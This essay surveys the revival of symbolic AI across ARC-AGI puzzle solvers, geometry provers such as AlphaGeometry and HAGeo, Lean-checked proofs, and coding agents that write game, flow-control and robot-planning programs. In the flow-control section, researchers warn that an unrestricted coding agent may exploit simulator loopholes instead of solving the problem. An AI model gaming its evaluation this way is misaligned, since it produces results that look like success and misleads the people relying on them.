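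Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped better because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for speed and trained new networks, which took 1:17 on the training track. Of those that had learned to finish it, 76% also finished the first unfamiliar track and 69% the second. (Only 13 of 30 training runs produced a network that could finish the training track at all, so the networks were not reliable learners.)

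In another test, a simulated robot learned tasks on a small grid and then had to do them on one of 100 × 100 squares. The programs got perfect scores on two of five tasks. A simple network got perfect scores on four when the experimenters gave it only its own last action and the same inputs as the programs, such as whether the square ahead was clear. Much of the programs' apparent advantage had come from the people who chose those few inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that need structures such as a stack, which are hard for networks to learn, and they want benchmarks that test for this.

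### Puzzles with a new rule each time

ARC-AGI, the benchmark family that includes these games, began in 2019 as a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. No two puzzles have the same rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is little to train a neural network on. The puzzles require only notions nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. The second version, ARC-AGI-2 (2025), left out puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of its puzzles combine several rules. People typically spend a little over two minutes on one.

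Suppose the rule is "turn the largest shape red". A program for it has three steps: find the shapes, pick the largest and recolor it. It is that short only if the language already has a primitive for finding shapes. Whoever writes that primitive must decide whether squares that touch only at a corner belong to the same shape, whether black is background, and whether one shape can have two colors. These decisions build a good deal of knowledge about the puzzles into the language.

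A hand-made language can easily suit some puzzles better than others. The solver in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* writes its programs in such a language. It solved 13.5% of the training puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI but only 3.5% of the evaluation puzzles, which are harder.

### AlexNot

The most direct recent test of purely symbolic AI is AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network. Case and Danger built it in 2026 to find out how far a system could get without deep learning, and they describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

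AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It scores candidates on their length and the errors they leave, so a slightly longer program scores better if it corrects enough of a shorter one's errors. The search is evolutionary. It keeps a population of programs, varies them and retains the better ones. Hand-written pattern matchers steer the search. For example, if the shapes in a puzzle keep their outlines and change only their colors, a matcher could direct the search toward programs that recolor. The search ends with a range of programs and their estimated probabilities, so AlexNot can offer a second guess, and a person can read every step that led to either guess.

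It scored 13.33% (16 out of 120) on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle. The top three entries in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and cost about 20 cents per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. AlexNot's figure implies a very low price for processor time, less than half a cent per hour, but at ten times that price AlexNot would still be more than 500 times cheaper than those entries.

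The scores are harder to compare than the costs because the contest entries were tested on private puzzles that no developer had seen. People chose AlexNot's primitives and pattern matchers, and anyone who has seen the public puzzles may choose ones that suit those puzzles.

Hidden puzzles did come into a second experiment, in which Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025. Together they scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the site that hosts the contest. NVARC's 24.03% was its final score on the private puzzles. On the 2025 leaderboard it had 27.64%, so AlexNot probably added about four points. It needed less than five minutes for all 240 hidden puzzles, and giving those minutes back to NVARC would hardly have helped it. AlexNot therefore has a good claim to be viable as a component of NVARC, but NVARC is now far behind the leading systems:

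| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (June 2025) | 8.6% | Semi-private |
| AlexNot (2026) | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC (2025) | 24.03% | Private |
| AlexNot with NVARC (2026) | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard |
| Small neural network trained from scratch (2026) | 35.69% | Kaggle leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.4% | Semi-private |
| Fields Model (December 2026) | 91.25% | Private |

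(ARC Prize keeps the semi-private puzzles unpublished but sends them to companies' models for testing. Only contest entries that run offline see the private ones.)

In June 2025 Claude Opus 4 had the best score among the models ARC Prize listed, at $1.93 per puzzle. AlexNot would have looked competitive then. Thirteen months later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score more than ten times as high, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described GPT-5.6 as passing 90% at negligible cost per puzzle.

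*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% within Kaggle's computing limits in the 2026 contest, whose results came out on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won. Faisal attributes the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and systems that adapt during the test, but doesn't separate their effects, so symbolic parts may have contributed something. The small network in the table, which has 76 million weights and is tiny by current standards, beat AlexNot and NVARC combined.

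AlexNot does better against neural systems that start with almost no prior knowledge. CompressARC, one of the prize-winning papers of 2025, also looks for the shortest description of a puzzle, but by training a neural network on that puzzle alone. It scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half and scored 7% on the same benchmark. These are fairer comparisons for a program that runs for 30 seconds, and AlexNot scored about twice as high as the better of the two. However, both networks had to learn what a shape is, while AlexNot's makers could build such concepts in.

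Program search itself does very well on these puzzles when a strong language model proposes the programs. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes candidate programs and then revises the promising ones. The method scored 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34% with a model whose weights anyone can download. Imbue found that it doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models, so the search matters, but the gap between 34% and 95% comes from the network that proposes the programs.

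SOAR, another 2025 prize winner, goes further than DreamCoder in this direction. It trains a language model on the record of its own searches, so it stores what it learns in the network's weights instead of in a library. It solved up to 52% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI without any hand-made language.

Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic reasoning can make AI cheaper and easier to check. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and they sketch a successor that would combine AlexNot with language models and DreamCoder. A variant of AlexNot also rediscovered known differential equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements, a task that suits symbols because the answer is a short formula.

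AlexNot could use a thousand times more computation and still cost less per puzzle than NVARC's 20 cents. But with 40 options at each step, that would extend a blind search by less than two steps. The rest of the improvement would have to come from better guidance or better primitives. The result to watch for is a program of this kind that learns on its own what a shape is and keeps scoring higher on hidden puzzles as it gets more time.

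## The view that symbolic engines return as parts of neural systems

AlexNot scored far below the best neural systems, but adding it to NVARC, a stronger neural system, raised NVARC's score by about four points. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbolic components, expect this to happen often. They think the leading models will need symbolic engines to become reliable, but they don't expect a purely symbolic system to catch up with those models.

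### What each half lacks

Belle and Marcus make the familiar criticisms of pure logic that written knowledge is never complete, that everyday rules have exceptions, and that images and sounds contain too much detail for hand-written formulas.

They list more faults in neural networks. Networks need a lot of data, can't easily absorb what experts already know, give no reasons that people can check, and do worse when the world stops resembling their training data. Networks also offer no guarantees. One trained on a million valid car orders may occasionally pair the big battery with the strong axle, while a SAT solver given the constraint never will. Belle and Marcus conclude that combining the two approaches is probably necessary for progress toward general AI, though not sufficient.

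Errors also accumulate over long chains of reasoning, and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, thinks symbols can solve this problem. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 100 steps in a row right about 37% of the time. An exact rule works as well at the hundredth step as at the first. Suppose a network learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller, and a program extracts from it the rule that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. The rule holds for any number of towers, and it also holds for numbers if "greater" replaces "taller".

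D'Avila Garcez proposes a cycle in which developers train a network for a while, extract rules from it, reason about the rules, build the results into a smaller network, and start again. He predicts that such systems will need less and less data as they reuse what they have learned, and expects major progress within a decade.

The argument about errors works only if the extracted rules are exact, as the rule about towers is. If each of 100 rules holds in 99% of cases, and the exceptions are independent, then a valid deduction that uses all of them can again be relied on only about 37% of the time. Mathematics has exact rules, but most rules that apply in a garage have exceptions. Extracting rules is also hard. d'Avila Garcez calls it the main bottleneck and says it may be impossible for large language models, so his program has its own knowledge-acquisition problem.

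He also declared in December 2025 that relying on scale alone had failed. Models have become much more capable since then, but they also run code and use other tools, so their progress doesn't show what scale alone can do. Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because researchers can switch off the symbolic part and count how many problems the system still solves.

### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

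Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a triangle with equal sides AB and AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are also equal.

1. A symbolic engine applies its rules to the given facts, adds every conclusion to the list, and repeats this until nothing new follows. It doesn't reach the goal.
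2. A language model reads the problem and proposes a new point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes with the larger diagram. BD now equals DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides. They are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

On harder problems, the engine and the network alternate until they find a proof or reach a limit. One problem from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, required adding three points to the diagram.

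One half of the engine applies geometric rules by forward chaining, like the program in the garage. The other half turns relations among angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations and solves them. Neither half can introduce a new point, and there are infinitely many points to choose from. Other kinds of proof search have the same difficulty with lemmas and abbreviations.

People have written few geometry proofs in a form that computers can read, so Trinh and colleagues used the symbolic engine to produce all of the network's training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and used the engine to deduce what followed from each, which gave them 100 million different theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs needed a point that the theorem didn't mention, and the network learned from these which points to add.

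AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the Olympiads of 2000 to 2022. Its symbolic engine alone solved 14. The engine solved 18 with hand-written heuristics for adding points, and 15 with points suggested by GPT-4, a general language model. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write whole proofs itself. The average gold medalist would have solved 25.9.

### Wu's method and random points

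Those results made the network look indispensable, since no system without one had come close. Within three months, a method the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün had published in 1978 changed that.

Wu's method turns geometry into algebra. Consider the theorem that a triangle drawn inside a half circle, with the diameter as one side, has a right angle. Put the center of the circle at (0, 0), the ends of the diameter at (−r, 0) and (r, 0), and the third corner at (x, y). That corner lies on the circle if

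x² + y² − r² = 0

and the angle there is a right angle if

(x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0

The second equation multiplies out to the first, so the theorem is true. Harder problems produce many equations, and the method eliminates variables by repeatedly dividing one polynomial by another. If the conclusion's final remainder is zero, the theorem holds except in degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. The method gives a correct answer but not a proof that people would want to read.

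Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems, allowing up to 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it on a laptop for at most five minutes per problem. It solved 15, all but one of them within five seconds. Combined with AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, it solved 21. Wu's method alone solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, so the two together solved 27.

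Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the network altogether. They made the engine about 20 times faster, added points at random, and solved 25 problems. (They credit AlphaGeometry with only 24, because one of its proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line. The faulty step was a deduction, which is the engine's job, and they suspect a programming mistake.)

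The full system, HAGeo, prioritizes points with special positions in an accurate drawing, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to fall on a circle. It picks a few candidates, runs the engine, and tries again with others if that fails, up to 4,096 times. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors.

Google DeepMind meanwhile built AlphaGeometry2, which has stronger language models, more training data and a symbolic engine more than 300 times faster than the original's (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). It solved all 30 problems.

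| System | Neural network? | Solved, out of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Yes | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method | No | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | No | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with Wu's method | No | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
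| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| HAGeo | No | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

The engine accounted for most of these systems' performance. Random points worked about as well as those from AlphaGeometry's network once the engine was fast enough to try thousands of them. But when Chervonyi and colleagues had AlphaGeometry2's language models, which had trained on whole proofs, write proofs without the engine, most of the individual steps were valid but the models couldn't complete a proof. The engine therefore passes the test for viability as a component, at least within AlphaGeometry2.

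Thirty problems are too few to separate the best systems, so Duan and colleagues assembled 409 more and had people rate their difficulty. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of these, random points 50% and HAGeo 64%. The comparison probably understates AlphaGeometry's ability, because it kept only 16 candidate constructions at each stage of its search, compared with 512 in the original experiments. Quadrupling HAGeo's attempts raised its total only from 263 to 287, and it solved just 2 of the 22 hardest problems. A likely reason, given in *GenesisGeo* (2025), is that purely symbolic search becomes inefficient as the number of possible constructions grows.

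Researchers are still improving the engines. Many earlier ones measured angles in a way that can't distinguish 60° from 120°, which is convenient for some proofs but useless for calculating an angle. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Euclidea, an engine built on the axioms of Euclid's *Elements* that handles both proofs and calculations. It solved more problems than earlier formal geometry systems, but Li and colleagues still added a language model to propose points so that it could compete with the best systems on Olympiad problems.

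HAGeo is the closest example here to a revival of purely symbolic AI, but only in one narrow field. It also can't process problems written in ordinary language, so Duan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to translate them into HAGeo's formal language. Fewer than 20% of the translations passed an automatic check, and people corrected the rest by hand where the formal language could express the problem.

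### Lean as judge and teacher

Most of mathematics has no engine that can work out everything that follows from a few facts, so the symbolic part of AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, has a smaller role. The neural network proposes each step of the proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks whether the step is valid.

Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The network might propose rewriting the expression as n(n + 1). Lean confirms that the step is valid and returns the new goal. The network then proposes treating even and odd n separately, and Lean returns two goals, one for each case. If a step is invalid, Lean returns an error and the search tries a different one. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

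The network also learns from Lean's proof checks. After a successful search, training adjusts the network's weights so that it becomes more likely to propose the steps that worked. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, modeled AlphaProof on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Lean determines whether AlphaProof has found a valid proof, much as the rules of chess determine who has won a game.

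This removes the need for people to grade proofs, so AlphaProof could practice on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Even a bad translation is usable for practice, because it is still a precise statement the system can try to prove or disprove.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together finished one point short of a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists several later provers that also work in Lean, including DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Seed-Prover. It notes that such systems depended heavily on reliable symbolic checking to produce training data and to search for proofs. Without Lean, AlphaProof would have no way to recognize a finished proof and nothing to learn from.

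### Fifteen thousand pages

By 2026, AI agents were writing formal proofs on a much larger scale. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

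The next month the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced the new proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

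Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so these projects provide little evidence about whether checkers help to discover proofs. They do show that a checker helps with very long proofs, partly by catching mistakes. If each of 15,000 pages had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all the pages were sound would be about 3 in 10 million. A checker also lets dozens of agents work in parallel, because each can rely on the others' checked results without rereading the proofs.

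### Gold medals in ordinary prose

The case for Lean as an aid to discovery weakened at the 2025 Olympiad, where Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached the gold-medal level. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that both models worked entirely in natural language and earned full marks on five of the six problems. One of the five was a geometry problem. Five months earlier, Chervonyi and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of their 50 geometry problems.

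In 2024 the best result came from systems built around symbolic engines, and a year later models that wrote prose did better. The 2025 models were also stronger in general and might have solved the sixth problem with Lean's help, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But their results show that a neural system doesn't need a symbolic engine to reason at this level. Belle and Marcus, whose paper appeared after the contest, cite AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as evidence for their view and don't discuss the models that won gold by writing proofs in prose.

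Two defenses remain. One is that symbolic engines may have helped train the winning models, even if none was running during the contest. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, suspects that most modern models learn partly from data generated by symbolic rules, but concedes that the companies reveal little about this. A checker that was essential in training would count as a viable component. Only the companies could test whether it was essential, by training the same model without it.

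The other defense is that people graded the prose proofs. People can grade a few pages of high-school mathematics, but not 15,000 pages written in 24 days. The role of symbolic checkers is therefore most secure where AI produces more mathematics than people can read. They would lose even that role if neural networks learned to check proofs as reliably as Lean does, but nobody has yet shown that neural networks can.

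### Does running code count?

Few users of AI need formal proofs, but many use models that write and run short programs. In 2023, OpenAI introduced Code Interpreter, which lets a language model write Python code and have an ordinary Python interpreter run it. Marcus argues that this makes the whole system neurosymbolic and vindicates what he has said for decades. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, agrees that the combination is "obviously" neurosymbolic.

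Marcus's best example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one ring at a time, without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Eight rings take 255 moves. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that models failed at about this size when they had to write out every move. Another group showed that models did much better when they could write a program instead. Accumulating errors would explain the difference. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete all 255 only 77% of the time, and with twenty rings, which take more than a million moves, it would have practically no chance. A program of a few lines solves the puzzle for any number of rings.

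He also cites results that xAI released for its model Grok 4, which scored much higher on a difficult exam when it could use tools. That evidence is weaker because the tools included internet search as well as Python, and looking up an answer isn't symbolic reasoning.

Marcus went further in 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points, much of it IF-THEN conditions, and says that Minsky and McCarthy would have recognized it at once. He thinks Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scale.

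The leaked code doesn't support that conclusion. Almost every large program contains hundreds of IF-THEN conditions. Claude Code would stop working without that section, as any program would without its main loop. To show that the symbolic part explains the quality, someone would have to run the same model in a much simpler program, and a weaker model in Claude Code, and compare the scores. In Imbue's experiment on ARC-AGI-2, a partial test of this kind, the same symbolic search did far better with a stronger language model.

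Marcus's own forecasts also fit the theory poorly. In July 2025 he wrote that coding agents "inevitably fall apart" on more complex tasks that require reasoning, but nine months later he called one of them the biggest advance since the language model. Coding agents already combined language models with symbolic tools in July 2025, so if that combination were decisive, they should have been good then.

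A more basic reply is that using tools isn't symbolic AI in the original sense. MYCIN's rules contained medical knowledge, and its inference engine used them to reach a diagnosis. A Python interpreter contains no knowledge of medicine, geometry or the Tower of Hanoi. When a language model writes a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the method comes from the network, and the interpreter executes it exactly.

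Even supporters of neurosymbolic AI disagree about which systems count as neurosymbolic. d'Avila Garcez says a neural network counts when it writes a program that the system then executes, but not just because programmers wrote it in Python or because its inputs and outputs are words. Marcus is more cautious in his paper with Belle than in his essays. In a footnote, they say it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, and they leave the question open.

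What a tool does matters more than its name. An interpreter that only multiplies two numbers is acting as a calculator. If the model writes constraints and calls a SAT solver to solve them, the solver performs inference and could pass the test for a component. Python can do either job, so a forecast that counts every model with a code interpreter would overstate how far symbolic AI has returned.

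The same distinction helps with objections to adding symbolic parts to neural networks. Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". That is a good objection to typing expert knowledge into a model, but it hardly applies to an interpreter, which contains no expert knowledge and can run whatever program the network writes. Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Standard training can't send corrections back through a Python interpreter or Lean, because knowing only that a program worked or failed doesn't tell you which small change in the weights would have helped. AlphaProof got around this by rewarding the network for whole proofs that passed.

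## The view that coding agents will write the rules

Once a language model has written a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi, anyone can run the program without the model. Some researchers want to do the same on a far larger scale, using coding agents to build whole rule systems that then work on their own. Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise software over many steps.

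*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) argues that many hand-written rules were good enough but too expensive to maintain. A programmer adds a rule to fix one case and breaks another, patches that the next day, and before long nobody dares to delete anything. Weng compares this work to spinning thread by hand before the Industrial Revolution, and coding agents to the spinning machines. If this is right, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck was mostly a labor cost, and that cost is now falling. Symbolic AI could then become viable as a product, though not in the strong sense.

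### From 387 to 864

Weng helps maintain EnvPool, software that runs simulated games for AI research, and wanted automatic players that needed little computing power to test the games with. Weng first asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. Weng then asked for a continuing process instead of a finished program, an approach Weng calls heuristic learning. The agent tries out the controls, writes code that reads the state of the game, writes rules for choosing moves, and plays full games. It logs the scores, studies replays of the failures and edits the rules. Then it simplifies the code and reruns earlier tests to check that nothing broke. The language model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns about the game ends up in code, tests and notes.

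In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the maximum score is 864. The agent's first rules predicted where the ball would come down and scored 99. A later version got stuck at 387. It never missed the ball, but the replay showed the ball repeating a path that hit no bricks. To knock the ball onto a new path, the agent added a rule that aimed the paddle slightly off the predicted landing spot after about a thousand steps without a point. That raised the score to 507.

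The paddle now overshot when a fast ball came in low. The agent made it aim for where such a ball would be three steps later, and the score jumped to 839. The last 25 points came from correcting an earlier fix, a deliberate mis-aiming that pulled the paddle out of position late in the game. The agent made the offset shrink as the ball came closer, and also allowed for the one-step delay between a command and the paddle's movement. The program then scored 864 in all three games.

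This version read the ball's position from the game's memory. The agent later replaced that part with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colors on the screen. After seven more games, the new version also scored 864. Weng points out that seven games were enough only because the agent had already worked out the strategy.

### A walking robot and 57 games

Breakout suits this method because its physics is simple and a person can see on video what went wrong. Ant, a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints, is harder. The agent's first program swung the left and right legs in opposite rhythm and scored about 2,290 points. Steering corrections and a more complex rhythm raised the score to 3,162. The agent then added planning. At every step, the program tries dozens of small variations on the rhythm in a simulation and carries out the first movement of the best one. This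 version averaged just over 6,000 points. The same approach scored about 11,800 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Both scores are in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results.

These programs have an advantage because they plan with a simulator of the robot's body, which lets them test a movement before making it. A network trained in the standard way acts without a simulator, and a real robot would have only an approximate one.

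Weng also ran the agent without human help on all 57 games of a standard Atari collection, playing each game three times from the screen and three times from the game's memory, for 342 runs. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human baseline is 1. After a million steps, the programs that used the screen had a median score of 0.32 across the games, well above PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning method. After almost ten million steps, the programs had reached 0.81, but two versions of PPO had reached 0.88 and 0.92. PPO was much stronger on games such as Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. Neural networks can also improve much further with more practice. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games after tens of billions of frames of play.

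The agent's clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer has to make many correct moves in a row before earning any points. One run scored 400, but its program was a fixed script of 86 short sequences of moves that didn't react to the screen. Weng concludes that such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes, and that ordinary if-then rules can't represent these abilities well.

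### Fluids and robot arms

Other groups have since tried heuristic learning on engineering problems. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested it on 13 simulated problems, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. For each problem, the paper compared the coding agents' best program with the best of three deep reinforcement learning methods, with the same number of simulation steps allowed for both. The programs did better on eight problems, equally well on two and worse on three. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the neural network.

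Garnier and colleagues prohibited neural networks in the programs. They also prohibited copying the simulator to look ahead, which would probably have disqualified Weng's Ant. They warn that an agent without such restrictions may exploit loopholes in the simulator instead of solving the problem.

The resulting programs are short enough to print. In one problem, five jets have to flatten the waves on a falling film of liquid, but the sensors are upstream, so they detect each wave before it reaches the jets. The agent's program describes a wave by four numbers, including its slope and curvature, and acts on them eleven steps later. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets, the agent kept this structure and changed a few constants, including the delay, which fell from eleven steps to eight. Codex cost about $12 per problem.

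*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to the test for a product. The researchers gave agents $20 of model usage to write a program for each of 28 simulated robot environments, with tasks such as packing parts and clearing obstacles. They then switched off the language model and ran each program on 100 new versions of its task. Planners that engineers had already built for 16 of the environments solved 47% of the tasks. The agents' programs solved 56% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% with Claude Opus 5 and 95% with GPT-6 Astra. Where the researchers compared computing time, Astra's programs took half a second per task and the planners took 29 seconds.

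The agents achieved this partly by experimenting. One couldn't directly read the position of the robot's hand, so it gripped a cube, moved the arm and used the cube's position to locate the hand. This cut the error in its model of the arm from 39 millimeters to less than 2. Some programs failed in a way familiar from expert systems. In a sorting task, Astra's programs guessed each cube's bin from its place in a list, which worked with four cubes and failed every time with twenty.

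The study is limited evidence about a revival because the programs received the exact position of every object, so they didn't have to perceive anything. Their opponents were also planners built by people, so the results show that the agents could outdo human engineers, but not that they could outdo a trained neural network.

### Agents against human programmers

A larger contest between agents and people draws on a student competition at Tsinghua University, where entrants write programs each year to play a new game against each other. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 12 of the games and 1,920 archived programs, and let agents revise their own entries after studying matches. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, came first in six games, and no agent came first in the other six.

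Agents seem to do better in games with shorter rulebooks. They reached first place in five of the six games with the shortest formal descriptions but only one of the six with the longest. Persistence helped less than Weng's argument would suggest. Yang and colleagues tripled the number of matches for one model, GLM-5.3, on four games where it had done badly, and it climbed a few places in two of them and kept the same rank in the others. Its edits also often made its results worse. In a game called Dorado it rose from 41st to 2nd, but two changes along the way dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and it had to restore an older version.

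Agents do very well when the program they improve is itself a symbolic engine. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes agents that started with five SAT solvers from the 2024 competition. They rewrote the code, tested it on that competition's formulas and discarded versions that gave wrong answers. Several of the resulting solvers beat the winners of the 2025 competition.

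Planners have improved in a similar way. A planner's search relies on a heuristic, a formula that estimates how far each situation is from the goal. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) used a language model to vary such formulas repeatedly, keeping the better ones. On competition problems held back for testing, the evolved heuristics solved more tasks than the strongest hand-made ones and took less total time.

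Some planners also guarantee the shortest plan, which requires a heuristic that never overestimates the number of steps left. If a van has five parcels left and can deliver at most one per step, five is a safe estimate, but ten might be too high. The agents in *LeanPlan* (2026) wrote heuristics and proofs that the heuristics never overestimate, and Lean checked the proofs. Across 13 kinds of problem, the resulting planner solved more tasks overall than Scorpion, a leading planner built by people. The proofs hold only under certain assumptions, which some of the test tasks don't meet.

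Solvers and planners have an exact measure of success and already work with formal statements. The coding agents made them faster without having to decide what any statement means.

### What the comparisons leave out

Weng's Atari experiment and the flow-control study compare methods using the same number of simulation steps. PPO starts from random weights and has to learn that the paddle moves and the ball bounces. A coding agent uses a language model that can already compute a rebound and was trained on text about Breakout, probably including other people's programs for the game. Weng acknowledges that the comparison leaves out the computation the agent uses. It also leaves out the enormous amount of computation used to train the language model beforehand.

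Whether it is fair to compare the methods by simulation steps depends on the purpose. It makes sense for an engineer who wants to reduce drag, who can rent a trained language model for $12 and may find that the simulations cost more. But the comparison is badly skewed as a test of which method learns more from the same experience. It also can't show whether rules can eventually match networks, because a head start might disappear with more training.

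In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had a language model write small functions that each measure something about a chess position, such as how close the pawns are to promotion. Decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests, then combined the measurements to estimate who would win. After training on 200,000 positions, the version best at choosing moves picked the same move as the chess program Stockfish 33.5% of the time, compared with 30.3% for a neural network trained on 50 million positions. The same kind of network reached 58.5% with 500 million positions, while the trees gained almost nothing from training on more than 200,000.

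Another concern is that the language models may have seen code for some of the benchmarks during training. Merler and colleagues can't rule this out, but they note that their agents found strategies the researchers had not seen in earlier work on these benchmarks, including ways of moving objects without grasping them.

None of these studies tested maintenance over years, although Weng's argument is mainly about maintenance. XCON's staff changed about 3,100 rules a year. At $12 a change, which is what Garnier and colleagues paid for an entire program, an agent would cost about $37,000 a year, less than an engineer's salary. That supports Weng, but the agents in these experiments could use a simulator or a score to check whether a change had helped, and the environment stayed the same while they worked. XCON needed people who knew that a new cabinet had gone on sale and could recognize a wrong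 configuration. An agent could take over that work only where catalogs, repair records or similar data would reveal its mistakes.

### Counting palm trees

In the robot study, the simulator gave each program the location of every object. A former robotics developer, in an online discussion of whether vast numbers of AI programmers could revive symbolic AI, argued that rules can't supply that information. The developer's example was a function that counts the palm trees in a high-resolution photograph, which to a computer is a grid of about 25 million numbers. The developer argued that any function that succeeded would itself be a huge, unreadable mass of numbers. Categories have fuzzy edges and unexpected cases keep arising, so a program simple enough to read would leave out too much. The developer thought that a large number of superintelligent programmers might build a chatbot by hand,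 but that anyone could defeat it by putting it in an unfamiliar situation.

Another participant replied that rules have an advantage when data are scarce. Newton's laws fit in a few lines of code, so nobody should train a network on 10,000 observations to predict the positions of the planets. A robot learning a new job may also see only a handful of examples. This is a good reason to expect rules when data are scarce, but the planets are an easy case because astronomers had already turned points of light into positions, which is the step the palm-tree objection is about.

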